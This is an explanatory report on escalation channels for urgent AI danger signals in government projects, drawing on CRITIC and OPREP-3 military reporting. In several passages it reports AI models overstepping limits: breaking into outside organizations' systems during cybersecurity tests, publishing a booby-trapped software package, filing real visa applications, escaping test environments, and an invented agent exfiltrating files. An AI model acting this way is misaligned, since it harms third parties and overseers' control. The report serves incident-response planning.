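# Fast escalation channels for urgent AI danger signals inside government projects

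## What a fast escalation channel does and which steps take time

A fast escalation channel is a standing route that takes a warning, within minutes, from the person who notices a danger to someone who can act on it, bypassing the normal layers of review. The United States built such channels during the Cold War for urgent intelligence and military incidents. The people who saw trouble first were often junior and far from the capital, and they had little power to respond.

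Advanced AI poses much the same problem. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects the technical teams who work directly with models to be the first to know of a new risk, while a board and executive branch officials make the large decisions. Software may also be the first to detect a risk. In the summer of 2026, the AI developer Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside organizations' computers during tests. It then built a classifier, software that watches for a model trying to get out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks the suspect action, ends the task and alerts a human.

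That human now holds a danger signal, which is an observation suggesting that an AI system is causing, or may soon cause, serious harm or escape its operators' control. The clearest kind is a control incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines this as an event in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An engineer on the night shift can probably stop one test, but disconnecting a whole computing center or telling a foreign government that a model has reached its networks requires someone with more authority, who may be four levels up and asleep.

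### Six steps from danger to response

Between the first trace of a danger and a response to it, a warning passes through six steps.

1. Noticing. The clock starts when the danger first leaves a trace that somebody could have seen, such as a line in a log. It stops when a person or a monitoring tool recognizes the trace as a problem.
2. Deciding to report. The observer works out whether the matter is serious enough and whom to tell, perhaps after asking a colleague or a supervisor.
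3. Sending. The originator, meaning the person or office that first sends a warning, writes the message or picks up the phone. A written message gets a precedence, a label that fixes the order in which operators handle it; a higher precedence goes ahead of lower ones or interrupts them.
4. Delivery. The network carries the message to a watch center, an office with staff on duty day and night to receive warnings, check them and pass them on.
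5. Reading and checking. Somebody at the watch center opens the message, sends back an acknowledgement (a reply confirming that the warning has reached its intended recipient) and tries to find out whether it is true.
6. Acting. A person with the authority to respond chooses a response, and the order takes effect.

If the steps follow one another, the total delay is simply their sum:

T = t(notice) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(deliver) + t(check) + t(act)

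The formula is trivial, but it helps prevent the common mistake of buying a faster network and assuming that warnings will now arrive quickly. In an invented case, an AI agent in a government computing center starts copying files to an outside server at 2:00 a.m. A technician sees the traffic at 2:20 but isn't sure what it means. The technician doesn't want to wake a director over a misread log, and waits for a more experienced colleague, who comes in at 5:20 and says to report it. The table gives the delays in minutes, along with two possible improvements.

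| Step | As things stand | With a faster network | With a faster decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Deciding to report | 180 | 180 | 15 |
| Sending | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delivery | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Reading and checking | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Acting | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 280 | 251 | 115 |

The new network cuts delivery from 30 minutes to one minute, but the response still comes more than four hours after the copying began. Even instant delivery could save only 30 minutes. A rule that let the technician report within 15 minutes, without waiting for the colleague, would save 165 minutes and cost almost nothing to introduce.

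These numbers are made up, and different numbers would favor the network. Once the decision takes only 15 minutes, the half hour of delivery is more than a quarter of the remaining delay, and the engineers have a good case again. Which step takes longest depends on the organization, and the only way to find out is to time each step separately.

The deciding step may be slow in AI work because staff often have no agreed threshold to judge an observation against. A technician who doesn't know what counts as an emergency will tend to ask around before reporting one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It also found that companies' published safety frameworks had not settled on a consistent approach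 to escalation.

### When the simple sum misleads

The formula assumes one sender and one recipient. In an ordinary hierarchy, someone at each level has to read the warning, decide whether to pass it on, and then write and send a new version. If three managers stand between the technician and the director, and each takes 40 minutes, the hierarchy adds two hours. A fast escalation channel removes those two hours by skipping the managers, but it also removes whatever filtering they did. More false alarms will reach the watch center, and the time spent checking them may offset some of the time saved.

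The steps can also overlap. A technician with stop authority, which is permission given in advance to halt an activity without asking a superior, can end the copying at 2:20 and report it afterwards. Anthropic's classifier acts even earlier, blocking an action before it runs. In such cases, the sum of the steps overstates how long the danger lasts, but it still measures how long the leadership doesn't know about it. That delay matters if the same model is running in other places that the technician can't reach.

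When to report a danger depends on whether the observer can stop it alone. NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident management into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Notifying the government is part of the last stage. This order makes sense for a company that can shut down its own model and tell others later, but less sense for someone who has no power to respond, because the report then has to come before any response.

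### A real timeline

Accounts of AI incidents that include dates are still rare, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is detailed enough to compare with the six steps. The company gave its Claude models practice hacking exercises and told them they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In three separate incidents, a model got into an outside organization's real systems.

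The earliest of these incidents date from April 2026. Nobody at Anthropic or its partner noticed them, and neither did the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, which prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the search on Thursday, July 23, and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day after finding the first suspicious transcripts. It had identified all three incidents by Friday and notified the affected organizations on Monday, though it was still trying to reach one of them on July 30.

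So noticing the earliest incidents took at least twelve weeks, and the other steps together took about four days. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident that took even longer to notice. It happened in January, but the company found it only in a later search in August, because the July search had missed a set of transcripts.

Even a perfect escalation channel would have done almost nothing about those twelve weeks, because nobody had yet thought to send a warning. Rules that require prompt disclosure of incidents have the same limit. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a Claude model that failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anthropic disclosed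 this in October, and the White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Such a demand can shorten the time between noticing an incident and disclosing it, but not the time before anyone notices.

Channels still matter, though, especially as monitoring improves. Noticing took so long because Anthropic had mostly been reviewing samples of its test transcripts after the fact. With a classifier that raises an alarm in real time, noticing may shrink from weeks to seconds, and then nearly all the remaining delay lies in the five steps that follow. There can be very little time for those steps. In one of the July incidents, a model published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the roughly one hour before the registry's own security system removed it. A warning that took 280 minutes, as in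 the invented case, would have arrived long after the damage.

A quick alarm does not guarantee a quick response. Anthropic runs automated monitors over the environments in which it trains its models, and it found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. These were slow-moving quality-control problems, not emergencies. Still, the failure happened when people read and checked the flags, so a faster network would not have prevented it.

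### Two existing channels

The US government has decades of experience with urgent warnings, mostly from two systems. CRITIC designates intelligence that may need the immediate attention of the President and the National Security Council. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs CRITICOMM, the network that carries CRITIC messages ahead of other traffic.

US military units use an OPREP-3 to report a significant event or incident, normally by voice first and then in writing. Reports in its PINNACLE category cover events of national-level interest and go to the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon.

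### Messages that belong elsewhere

A channel that interrupts everyone has to carry very few messages, and periodic safety reports are the easiest to keep out of it. They describe the current risk from an organization's systems and come out on a schedule. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions risk reports every three to six months. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project require reports at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model grows by a set amount. Readers can take days over these reports. But she also recommends a report when a model shows a dangerous capability from a list drawn up in advance. Such a finding should not wait for the end of the quarter because, as she points out, the news may have to move at very short notice.

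Complaints about policy are harder to handle, because the people who make them may feel just as much urgency. An engineer who believes the project is training models too fast could be right, and ignoring the complaint could have terrible consequences. But a watch officer can't settle that dispute at 3 a.m. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate dissent channel for such complaints, modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's objection. The employee could stay anonymous by using a representative, and could appeal the result. She treats legal protection for whistleblowers, which shields the person who speaks but doesn't deliver the message, as a supplement to all these routes.

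A public alert goes in the opposite direction, from the authorities to the population, with instructions on what to do. An urgent warning may lead to one at the acting step. A watch center can investigate a doubtful warning and drop it with little harm, but an alert to millions of people is very hard to take back, so it calls for a higher standard of proof.

### Government AI projects

The phrase "government AI project" covers several things that already exist, as well as a centralized state program to build very capable AI, which does not yet exist. Hastings-Woodhouse analyzes a scenario in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project under its direct control. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise.

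The idea has had some official support. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-style AI program its top recommendation. But Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported that the commission offered no specific investment strategies, and Berg and Ho, in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, found it not entirely clear what such a project would involve. The principle is still disputed two years later. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against it, while Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for the state to take over the developers outright.

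Government agencies already develop and run advanced models. One example is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order of November 24, 2025, and involves all 17 of the department's national laboratories (Department of Energy, *DOE Genesis Mission Launched*, 2026). It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The department is building a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. The laboratories' own data and expertise will go into training the platform's "intelligence layer" (Myshatyn, *Genesis Mission*, 2026). The mission also relies on private companies, which had committed $2.5 billion in computing power, model access and other help by late November 2026. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for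 more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that around 15 federal agencies also participate and that Congress had not yet passed the mission's funding for fiscal 2027.

A centralized project would have one chain of command, so the designers of a fast escalation channel could at least name in advance the person who must receive a warning. Genesis, by contrast, is a federation. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 297 projects in its first-year portfolio, and one of the new awards will pay for a shared AI platform to design particle accelerators and run them autonomously across several laboratories. An operator who sees that platform ignore a safety limit at one laboratory may work for a contractor, while the underlying model may belong to a company in California and the same software may be running a machine in another state. Before sending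 a warning, the operator has to work out which of these organizations can switch the platform off and whom to call there at night.

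## CRITIC: intelligence messages that override other traffic

An official who learns of an urgent foreign danger marks a message CRITIC and gets it to NSA, whose equipment immediately forwards it to a fixed list of recipients, so the official doesn't have to work out whom to call. The system began on July 21, 1958, and its designers wanted such messages to reach the top of the government in about ten minutes. Nearly all public information about how it works comes from declassified documents, the most detailed of which cover its first few years.

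### Why urgent messages took nine hours

In the early 1950s, the organization that became NSA had no communications network of its own and relied on those of the Army, Navy and Air Force. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, Johnson's official NSA history, describes the route a message took. Staff at a listening post encrypted it and handed it to a communications center whose operators were not cleared to read it. It then traveled by radio through as many as six relay centers, and operators might have to re-encrypt it up to five times. Up to 30 percent of messages arrived too garbled to decipher and had to be sent again. A routine message took one or two days to reach Washington, where the Army's center needed about four more days to deliver it. Even the most critical information took at least five or six hours from interception, according to figures given to a review committee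 in 1953.

The relay centers were slow because operators moved messages by hand. A machine punched each incoming message into paper tape, then an operator coiled up the tape and carried it across the room to the outgoing circuit, where it might sit in a box until the line was free. Ralph Canine, NSA's first director, told field commanders in 1953 that he wanted a dedicated network that could return priority traffic within five to ten minutes. But each military service had to pay for its own part of the network, and every year the services put other purchases first.

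NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President?*, a short history that draws on Johnson's, traces the eventual reform to four episodes. When Israel attacked Egypt in October 1956, at the start of the Suez crisis, NSA's director issued an alert that took seven hours to leave the building. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising a few days later, while NSA was still in chaos. In October 1957 President Eisenhower learned of Sputnik 24 hours after its launch. In July 1958 US Marines landed in Lebanon one day after the Lebanese government asked for help, too quickly for NSA to adjust.

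Two of these episodes are weaker evidence for a faster channel than they seem. Johnson writes that NSA tracked the Soviet units in Hungary as they closed in on Budapest. There was enough information to foresee the takeover, but nobody put it together, and a faster network would only have delivered the same information sooner. The Lebanon crisis can't have prompted the plan, because a National Security Council (1958) draft directive on urgent intelligence communications already existed in January, six months before the Marines landed.

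The best evidence comes from the intelligence agencies' study, in autumn 1957, of reporting on a crisis between Turkey and Syria and of selected signs of Soviet military activity. *Notes on the Critic System*, which Tidwell wrote about a year after CRITIC began and the CIA released in 1994, summarizes the findings. Staff were handling many critically important items as routine, and these often took more than 24 hours to reach the White House. Messages of the kind that would later qualify as CRITIC took an average of nine and a half hours to get from the field reporter to the intelligence user in Washington.

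The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) for March 13 record a debate over the remedy. James Killian, the President's science adviser, told the Council that delays sometimes reached 50 hours or more. He called this first a management problem, and said someone had to set priorities so that important information entered the system quickly and trivia stayed out. He wanted a study of that before the government paid for more network. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA, described a plan for automatic relay centers abroad, to which the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected. The Council put off the directive and asked for a report on what communications were necessary and a definition of critical intelligence with uniform rules for recognizing it.

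By late July the agencies had agreed on a new draft, National Security Council (1958), which made the Secretary of Defense responsible for the communications and left the Director of Central Intelligence to define what counted as critical. In August, as Johnson tells it, NSA's new deputy director, Louis Tordella, briefed President Eisenhower. Tordella expected at least 90 percent of urgent warnings to come from intercepted communications, and said that NSA's planned network would cover 200 of the 245 places where such a warning might enter. Eisenhower asked the deputy secretary of defense whether it could be done, heard that it probably could, and approved it immediately. The services, which had underfunded the network for years, now cooperated because the order came from the President.

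### How a CRITIC message travels

The person in the field makes the first decision about whether information is critical. Tidwell thought this unavoidable, even though a reporter abroad lacks much of the information available in Washington and will sometimes misjudge. The Director of Central Intelligence therefore issued a list of specific categories that counted as critical. A reporter with information in one of them put the word CRITIC at the front of the message and sent it by the fastest means available.

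NSA next had to get the message past the relay centers without anyone having to carry it. It had worked for several years on an automatic switch but had never found one that all the services would accept, so its engineers adapted a commercial device, the Teletype Corporation's shunt box. The box could recognize a unique combination of letters, such as ZZZ. When those letters arrived, it opened the circuits all the way to Washington and kept everything else off them until the message had gone through, so nobody along the way had to read the message or judge its importance.

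Encryption had been another source of delay. With the older, off-line machines, an operator typed in the text and passed the encrypted version to someone else for transmission. The KW-26, which NSA introduced in 1957, encrypted each message as it went out over the line. It ran at up to 100 words a minute, nearly twice the previous speed. Each machine could serve only a single link between two points, so the network needed many of them, and NSA's own communications center had 336 at one time. NSA also planned to staff its relay centers entirely with people cleared to see intercepted communications, so that nobody would have to encrypt a message again by hand within the network to hide it from the operators.

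In March 1959 the Department of Defense's *Implementation of National Security Council Intelligence Directive No. 7* (1959) formally established the network, CRITICOMM. It gave critical messages overriding priority, put NSA's director in control of the traffic and called for the network to be substantially complete by the end of 1961. That year NSA had the Army run relay centers in Europe, Eritrea, the Philippines, Okinawa and Japan, the Navy run one in Hawaii, and the Air Force run those in England, Turkey and Alaska. All of them fed a central hub at NSA headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland.

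*Handling of Critical (CRITIC) Information*, a July 1979 memorandum in the CIA's files, describes an automatic procedure at Fort Meade that responded to three elements in an incoming message: NSA's address line, NSA's routing code and a precedence sign reserved for CRITIC. If all three were present, the system overrode all other high-precedence traffic and sent the message to all the designated recipients almost simultaneously. The aim was still delivery within ten minutes. A drawback of such automation is that it depends on the sender getting the format right when they are probably in a hurry.

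Accounts differ on how directly the early messages reached the White House. Tidwell writes that intelligence headquarters in Washington kept the right to evaluate a CRITIC before passing it there. Johnson writes that the White House was on the initial distribution list, along with most of the intelligence agencies. Both could be right if the message went straight to a communications room at the White House while analysts elsewhere decided whether it was worth the President's time. Either way, the system removed the reviewers between the field and Washington and left evaluation to people who had more information.

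Even on a fast network, a message can be delayed if the office receiving it is overloaded. CIA's *The Headquarters Signal Center* (1966), an internal history, describes the center that first received CRITIC messages for the agency. The center's monthly traffic grew from 350,000 word groups in 1953 to 3.36 million in 1958, and by 1957 its six operators needed regular overtime to keep up. In July 1958 the CIA transferred the center to its communications office, which gave it 17 people and the agency's first KW-26 machines. The staff also began printing multiple copies of cables as they arrived, so readers no longer had to wait for someone to copy them.

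### Who may send and who distributes

Under the 1979 memorandum, any US government official could start a CRITIC and get it to NSA by any suitably secure means, but only NSA had the authority and equipment to send it on to everyone. The information had to concern a foreign situation, so a malfunction in an American computing center would not have qualified.

This arrangement is easier to use and maintain than a list of telephone numbers because the originator needs to remember only one destination, and NSA can add or remove recipients without retraining thousands of potential senders. An operator who saw the accelerator platform in the Genesis Mission ignore a safety limit could report it much more easily with one address for all the laboratories and companies involved. However, the arrangement depends on NSA's automatic distribution, and the memorandum names no other part of the government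 that can replace it if it fails.

The right to originate a CRITIC now looks somewhat narrower. *Critical Information (CRITIC)*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence directive that has governed these messages since 2015, refers to any US government official in the intelligence community. It instructs officials who are unsure whether to send a CRITIC to send it.

The Department of Defense's *Critical Information Communications (CRITICOMM) System* (2014) assigns CRITICs FLASH OVERRIDE priority, which no other message can interrupt. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs can use this priority, but the commander of a US combatant command can use it only when declaring the highest state of alert or a defense emergency. A junior intelligence officer sending a CRITIC therefore uses a priority for that message that most generals never get to use.

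### How much faster it became

The declassified accounts give several delivery times, though they don't all measure the same stretch of the journey.

| Period | What was timed | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Fastest possible handling, from interception | 5 to 6 hours | Johnson |
| Autumn 1957 | Field reporter to Washington intelligence user, average | 9.5 hours | Tidwell |
| First months of CRITIC, 1958 | Field reporter to Washington intelligence user, average | About 1.5 hours | Tidwell |
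| End of the first year, 1959 | Field reporter to Washington intelligence user, average | An hour or less | Tidwell |
| About two years after the start | Delivery to the White House, average | 10 minutes | Johnson |

The delay found in the 1957 study exceeded the ten-minute goal by 560 minutes, and CRITIC cut about 480 of those minutes, or 86 percent, in its first few months. The new relay centers did not exist yet, and only a few KW-26 machines were in service. The main change was that reporters now had a label for urgent messages and everyone who handled them knew what it meant. Killian seems to have been right that the problem was primarily one of management.

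Equipment mattered more for the remaining 80 minutes. In April 1959, the Pentagon told Dulles that better procedures on existing lines had already shortened transmission times somewhat, but that consistent speeds of around ten minutes would depend more on automatic switching centers, which were expensive and not yet fully developed (Department of Defense, *Letter to Honorable Allen W. Dulles from Donald A*, 1959). Tidwell reports that by 1959 many test messages got through in well under ten minutes, but real ones seldom did.

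These averages probably make the system look faster than it was. Once CRITIC existed, they covered only messages that somebody had marked CRITIC. The 1957 study looked for important items that staff had treated as routine. If a reporter had made the same mistake in 1959, the message would have moved very slowly but would not have been counted in the CRITIC statistics. The ten-minute goal has a similar gap, because the committee that proposed it started the clock when somebody recognized that the information was critical. An analyst could spend three hours working out what an intercept meant, and the system would still meet its target. The goal covers only sending and delivery, two of the six steps between a danger and a response.

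### Why length mattered

Tidwell's chief complaint about the people in the field was that they wrote too much. Messages often ran to hundreds of word groups, and one reached 3,000. Government teleprinters at the time handled 60 or 100 words a minute, so the time a message occupied the line was its length divided by the speed:

t = n / r

Sending 3,000 groups takes 50 minutes at 60 words a minute and 30 minutes at 100, so no improvement in procedure could have delivered that message in ten minutes. Even if every other step took no time, the longest message that fits into ten minutes is 600 groups on the slower machines and 1,000 on the faster ones.

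With the old paper-tape relays it was much worse, because each center had to receive the whole message before an operator could start sending it on. A message that passed through k relay centers had to cross k + 1 links, one after another:

t = (k + 1) × n / r

The table applies both formulas, with six relay centers for the old route. It leaves out the time operators spent carrying tape or waiting for a free line.

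| Length in groups | Open circuit, 60 words a minute | Open circuit, 100 words a minute | Six tape relays, 60 words a minute | Six tape relays, 100 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 min | 1 min | 11.7 min | 7 min |
| 600 | 10 min | 6 min | 70 min | 42 min |
| 3,000 | 50 min | 30 min | 350 min | 210 min |

Even a 100-group message sent at 60 words a minute missed the ten-minute goal on the longest version of the old route. The shunt box cut the transmission time to one-seventh by clearing the circuit from end to end.

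Tidwell advised replacing long messages with a series of short ones sent as the situation developed. Modern networks have made transmission time negligible, but the advice still applies because people need time to write and read the messages. The State Department's 2005 instructions call for one or two lines of text.

### Extra addressees and foreign lines

The CRITIC label already stood for a complete list of recipients in Washington. Some reporters mistook it for an ordinary precedence that left the addressing to them, so they added more addressees. This gave operators more to process and delayed delivery to the intended recipients.

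In the worst case that Tidwell describes, a reporter addressed a CRITIC to General Nathan Twining, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Someone had to wake Twining in the middle of the night, and the proper recipients got nothing until he could authorize the message's release. The reporter presumably hoped that naming a very senior officer would get faster attention, but doing so added an approval step to a channel that otherwise had none.

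Headquarters staff had misconceptions too. Some expected every CRITIC to be momentous in itself, although certain reports become critical only in combination with others.

Tidwell expected training and experience to fix most of these faults. He was less hopeful about delays the government could not control. In a number of important countries, including those behind the Iron Curtain, the United States could not run its own communications and had to use commercial companies or state monopolies. These had no reason to recognize an American precedence, so they might send a CRITIC after ordinary telegrams. Some governments might have allowed American facilities in exchange for the same right in the United States, but US policy ruled that out. By April 1959 the Pentagon was working with the CIA on using some of the agency's facilities where military ones were unavailable.

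A government AI project that depends on private companies could have the same weak point. If the first person to notice a problem works for the company that supplies the model, the warning may start in that company's email or ticketing system, where a government precedence has no effect.

### The State Department's ten-minute exercise

Few people who might have to send a CRITIC will ever send a real one, so they have to practice. The State Department's *Handling Symbols* (2005), a chapter of its telecommunications handbook, requires every diplomatic post to run a CRITIC exercise once a year.

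After receiving notice from Washington to begin, the post's management officer tells the embassy duty officer to prepare a short text, which must include the words CRITIC EXERCISE so that nobody mistakes it for a real warning. The duty officer passes it to the post's communications staff, who put it into the required format with a stored template and send it. The Department's acknowledgement should arrive within ten minutes of the duty officer receiving the text. The management officer then reports the result by telegram.

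The templates are a sensible fix for the formatting problem, because staff can prepare the codes and routing in advance and fill in only the two lines that matter. Posts also have to explain the procedure in the duty officer's handbook, in a briefing for new arrivals, or both. But with one exercise a year, many of the people who take a turn as duty officer may never take part in one.

The exercise also leaves out the hardest part, deciding whether a report should be a CRITIC, because the management officer tells the duty officer that it is one. An exercise of this kind would not have revealed the technician's long hesitation in the invented case of the copied files. If the duty officer instead received an ambiguous report, with no hint about how to treat it, the exercise would time the decision as well. The clock also stops when the Department acknowledges the message, though nobody with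 the power to act may have read it by then.

The Pentagon's 2014 directive requires the military services and combatant commands to include CRITIC messages in all appropriate exercises. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must also provide for a separate CRITICOMM exercise system in joint training and monitor how well it performs.

### What remains secret

The Pentagon did not clear the 2014 directive for public release when issuing it, and has since released only a redacted copy. That copy confirms the priority and the exercises, but the section on NSA's specific duties is blank. Since NSA runs the network, the redaction removes most of what an outsider would want to know about how it works today.

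The detailed instructions are in the *Handbook of Standard Operating Procedures for Reporting Critical Information* and in an NSA directive, CR 1501. The handbook goes back at least to April 1976, when the Director of Central Intelligence approved a version, and in 2005 every diplomatic post kept a copy. Neither document's current text is public, so outsiders can't check who is on the distribution list now, how NSA authenticates a message, or what happens if the automatic distribution fails.

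Recent performance is just as hard to judge. Urgent messages arrived late when North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo* in 1968 and shot down an American EC-121 aircraft in 1969, so NSA's short history is too generous in concluding that CRITICOMM has given every president since Eisenhower timely warning of crises. Johnson's ten-minute average is more than sixty years old, and the ten minutes in the 1979 memorandum and the State Department's handbook are targets. The annual number of CRITICs and the share that are false alarms also appear to be unpublished.

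## OPREP-3: military incidents reported by voice first

An OPREP-3 can report trouble within the US military, such as an aircraft crash or the loss of a weapon, while a CRITIC has to concern a foreign situation. This makes the OPREP-3 the closer model for a government AI project, which would mostly report trouble with its own AI systems.

Outsiders can also study it much more easily. The Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026), which covers the Air Force and the Space Force, came out in July with no restriction on its release. For the Marines, the main document is the U.S. Marine Corps' *Operations Event/Incident Report (OPREP-3) Reporting* (2013), which an official catalog, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Publications Electronic Library (MCPEL)*, still lists as current. Both documents implement a joint manual for all the services and add service-specific rules.

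### From the unit to the Pentagon

Suppose an Air Force drone loses its radio link at 9:00 p.m. and crashes a few miles inside a neutral country. The steps in this invented case follow the 2026 instruction. At 9:04 the drone's operator tells the command post, a control room whose staff handle reports for the base's commander. The controller on duty looks up the crash in a matrix that matches event types to report types. A crash on foreign soil may affect relations with that country, so the controller picks PINNACLE. At 9:09 the wing commander approves the report by phone.

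At 9:11 the controller reports the loss of the drone, with the time and rough location, in the National Military Command Center's secure chat room, then immediately phones the Joint Staff's operations directorate. The military calls this a synchronous report, because both sides are present at the same time and the sender learns at once that the message has arrived.

The written report is due by 10:00. The controller sends it through the military's message system and by secure email, for the recipients to read when they can. Follow-up reports add new facts without repeating the old ones. If an event turns out not to have needed a report, the unit can withdraw it just by telling the higher command centers, which should make people more willing to send one early.

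The Air Force now posts in the chat room before it calls, so "voice first" is no longer quite accurate for that service. Marine units still telephone the command center and use chat as the backup. As early as 2015, the Air Force had made voice reports only a third option, for use when its reporting systems were down. Chat lets many people read the same words at once, but a message can sit unread, which is presumably why a phone call has to follow.

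Less serious Air Force reports don't require the call, but the service's watch center and the unit's parent command must each acknowledge them within five minutes. If they don't, the unit contacts the parent command for help. So if nobody reads a message, the unit finds out after five minutes, when there may still be time to send it another way.

### Flagwords

PINNACLE is a flagword, a code word at the head of a report that determines who receives it and how soon. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Operational Reporting (OPREP)* (2018), the manual that the 2026 instruction replaced, an event qualifies if it leads to a higher level of military action, has national-level interest, affects international relations or national policy, or causes immediate and widespread news coverage. Because of the last criterion, an event that is embarrassing but not dangerous can qualify.

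Some PINNACLE reports carry an additional flagword, so the watch officer knows the type of event from the start of the call. NUCFLASH is for an event that could create a risk of nuclear war, such as an unexplained detonation or a nuclear-capable American aircraft leaving its approved flight plan when it could reach another nuclear power. It has the highest precedence of any OPREP-3. BROKEN ARROW covers an accident with an American nuclear weapon that carries no risk of war, and EMPTY QUIVER covers the theft or loss of one.

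Reports of events below the national level go to the leaders of the service concerned. A BEELINE report goes to the heads of the Air Force or Space Force, a NAVY BLUE to the Chief of Naval Operations, and a serious incident report to the Commandant of the Marine Corps. The Air Force forbids its lower commands to use PINNACLE and BEELINE for their own reporting systems. That should help the flagwords keep their meaning, since people would soon stop responding urgently to them if they were also used for minor incidents.

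With so many categories, a controller in a hurry will sometimes pick the wrong one. Several rules limit the damage:

- If an event fits more than one category, an Air Force unit uses the highest.
- The Air Force and Space Force watch centers check every incoming report to see whether it belongs in a higher category.
- If new information makes an event more serious, the unit sends a fresh report at the higher level.
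- Marines who aren't sure whether an event is reportable have to report it.

None of the flagwords in these documents is specific to AI. A unit whose AI agent had switched off its own monitoring would have to fit the event into PINNACLE's general wording, or rely on its commander to judge that headquarters should know.

### Deadlines and when the clock starts

The table gives the main limits. They run in minutes, whereas governments usually give AI developers hours or days to report an incident.

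| Report | Rules | First report | Written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINNACLE NUCFLASH | Department of the Air Force, 2026 | 5 minutes from the incident | 1 hour from the incident |
| PINNACLE | Department of the Air Force, 2026 | 15 minutes from the incident | 1 hour from the incident |
| BEELINE | Department of the Air Force, 2026 | 30 minutes from the incident | 1 hour from acknowledgement of the first report |
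| PINNACLE | U.S. Marine Corps, 2013 | 15 minutes from awareness | 1 hour from awareness |
| Serious incident report | U.S. Marine Corps, 2013 | 30 minutes from the event or awareness | 6 hours from the event or awareness |

The two 15-minute limits for PINNACLE look the same but cover different steps. The Air Force clock starts with the incident, so it includes the time before anybody notices:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(deliver) ≤ 15 minutes

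The Marine clock starts when the unit becomes aware:

t(decide) + t(send) + t(deliver) ≤ 15 minutes

In the earlier invented case, an AI agent began copying files at 2:00 a.m. and a technician saw the traffic at 2:20. A PINNACLE report would have been due at 2:15 under the Air Force's rule, before the technician saw the traffic, and at 2:35 under the Marines' rule. The warning would have missed both deadlines by hours, since the first four steps took 240 minutes, including the 20 before the technician noticed.

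Starting the clock at the incident helps expose poor monitoring, because late detection makes the report late. But a unit can't report what it hasn't seen, which may be why the 2026 instruction calls its limits "timing goals". Starting the clock when the unit becomes aware is fairer to the unit, but people may disagree about when that was, since a technician may have known an hour before the commander did.

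The Air Force's rules have become looser in other ways. The 2018 manual called its limits requirements and allowed only 15 minutes for a BEELINE. It also required command posts to train commanders within 30 days of arrival and twice a year afterwards, whereas the new instruction allows 60 days and requires only annual training. The Department of the Air Force gives no reasons for these changes, which may reflect what units could manage. The five- and 15-minute limits for the most serious events did not change, however.

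The time limits also don't always match the seriousness of the event. According to the 2013 Marine order, the Navy required its units to report incidents of no national interest by voice within five minutes, a third of the time allowed for most PINNACLE reports. The Army wanted a voice report "immediately" and a written one within 12 or 24 hours. The order's 15-minute limit for the Air Force's BEELINE reports is certainly out of date, and these figures may be too.

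### Reporting before the facts are in

Every document on the system contains some version of the rule that an incomplete report on time is better than a complete one that arrives late. A Marine unit's first call should give the date, time and place, who was involved and a general description of what happened. The unit must not delay the call beyond 30 minutes to gather more information. The Air Force's 2018 manual allowed a one-line first notice, and the service's 2026 instruction forbids its watch centers to delay a report over grammar or punctuation.

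*U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*, an unofficial compilation of older guidance, includes a fictional example of how little a first report needs to contain. At 4:19 one morning in March 1993, a naval unit telephones to report, in two sentences, that an aircraft with a nuclear warhead crashed near a Russian battle group at 4:15. The written report adds the coordinates, an estimated distance from the coast and the fact that the pilot ejected.

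Another example in the same compilation is less convincing because the caller knows more than anyone could learn in the time available. One minute after a truck carrying a missile catches fire at Pearl Harbor, the caller reports two people dead, three injured, no radiation hazard and journalists on their way. The guidance told units not to delay a report to gather information, but people with a dozen items to fill in are still tempted to wait until they have the answers.

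Thresholds can cause the same kind of delay. Marine units must report an incident that causes at least $200,000 in property damage, but an official estimate could take days. The order therefore requires a report if the damage might reach that amount. A threshold for AI incidents could work the same way. An engineer who saw a model contact an outside server could then report it without first proving that the model had copied anything important.

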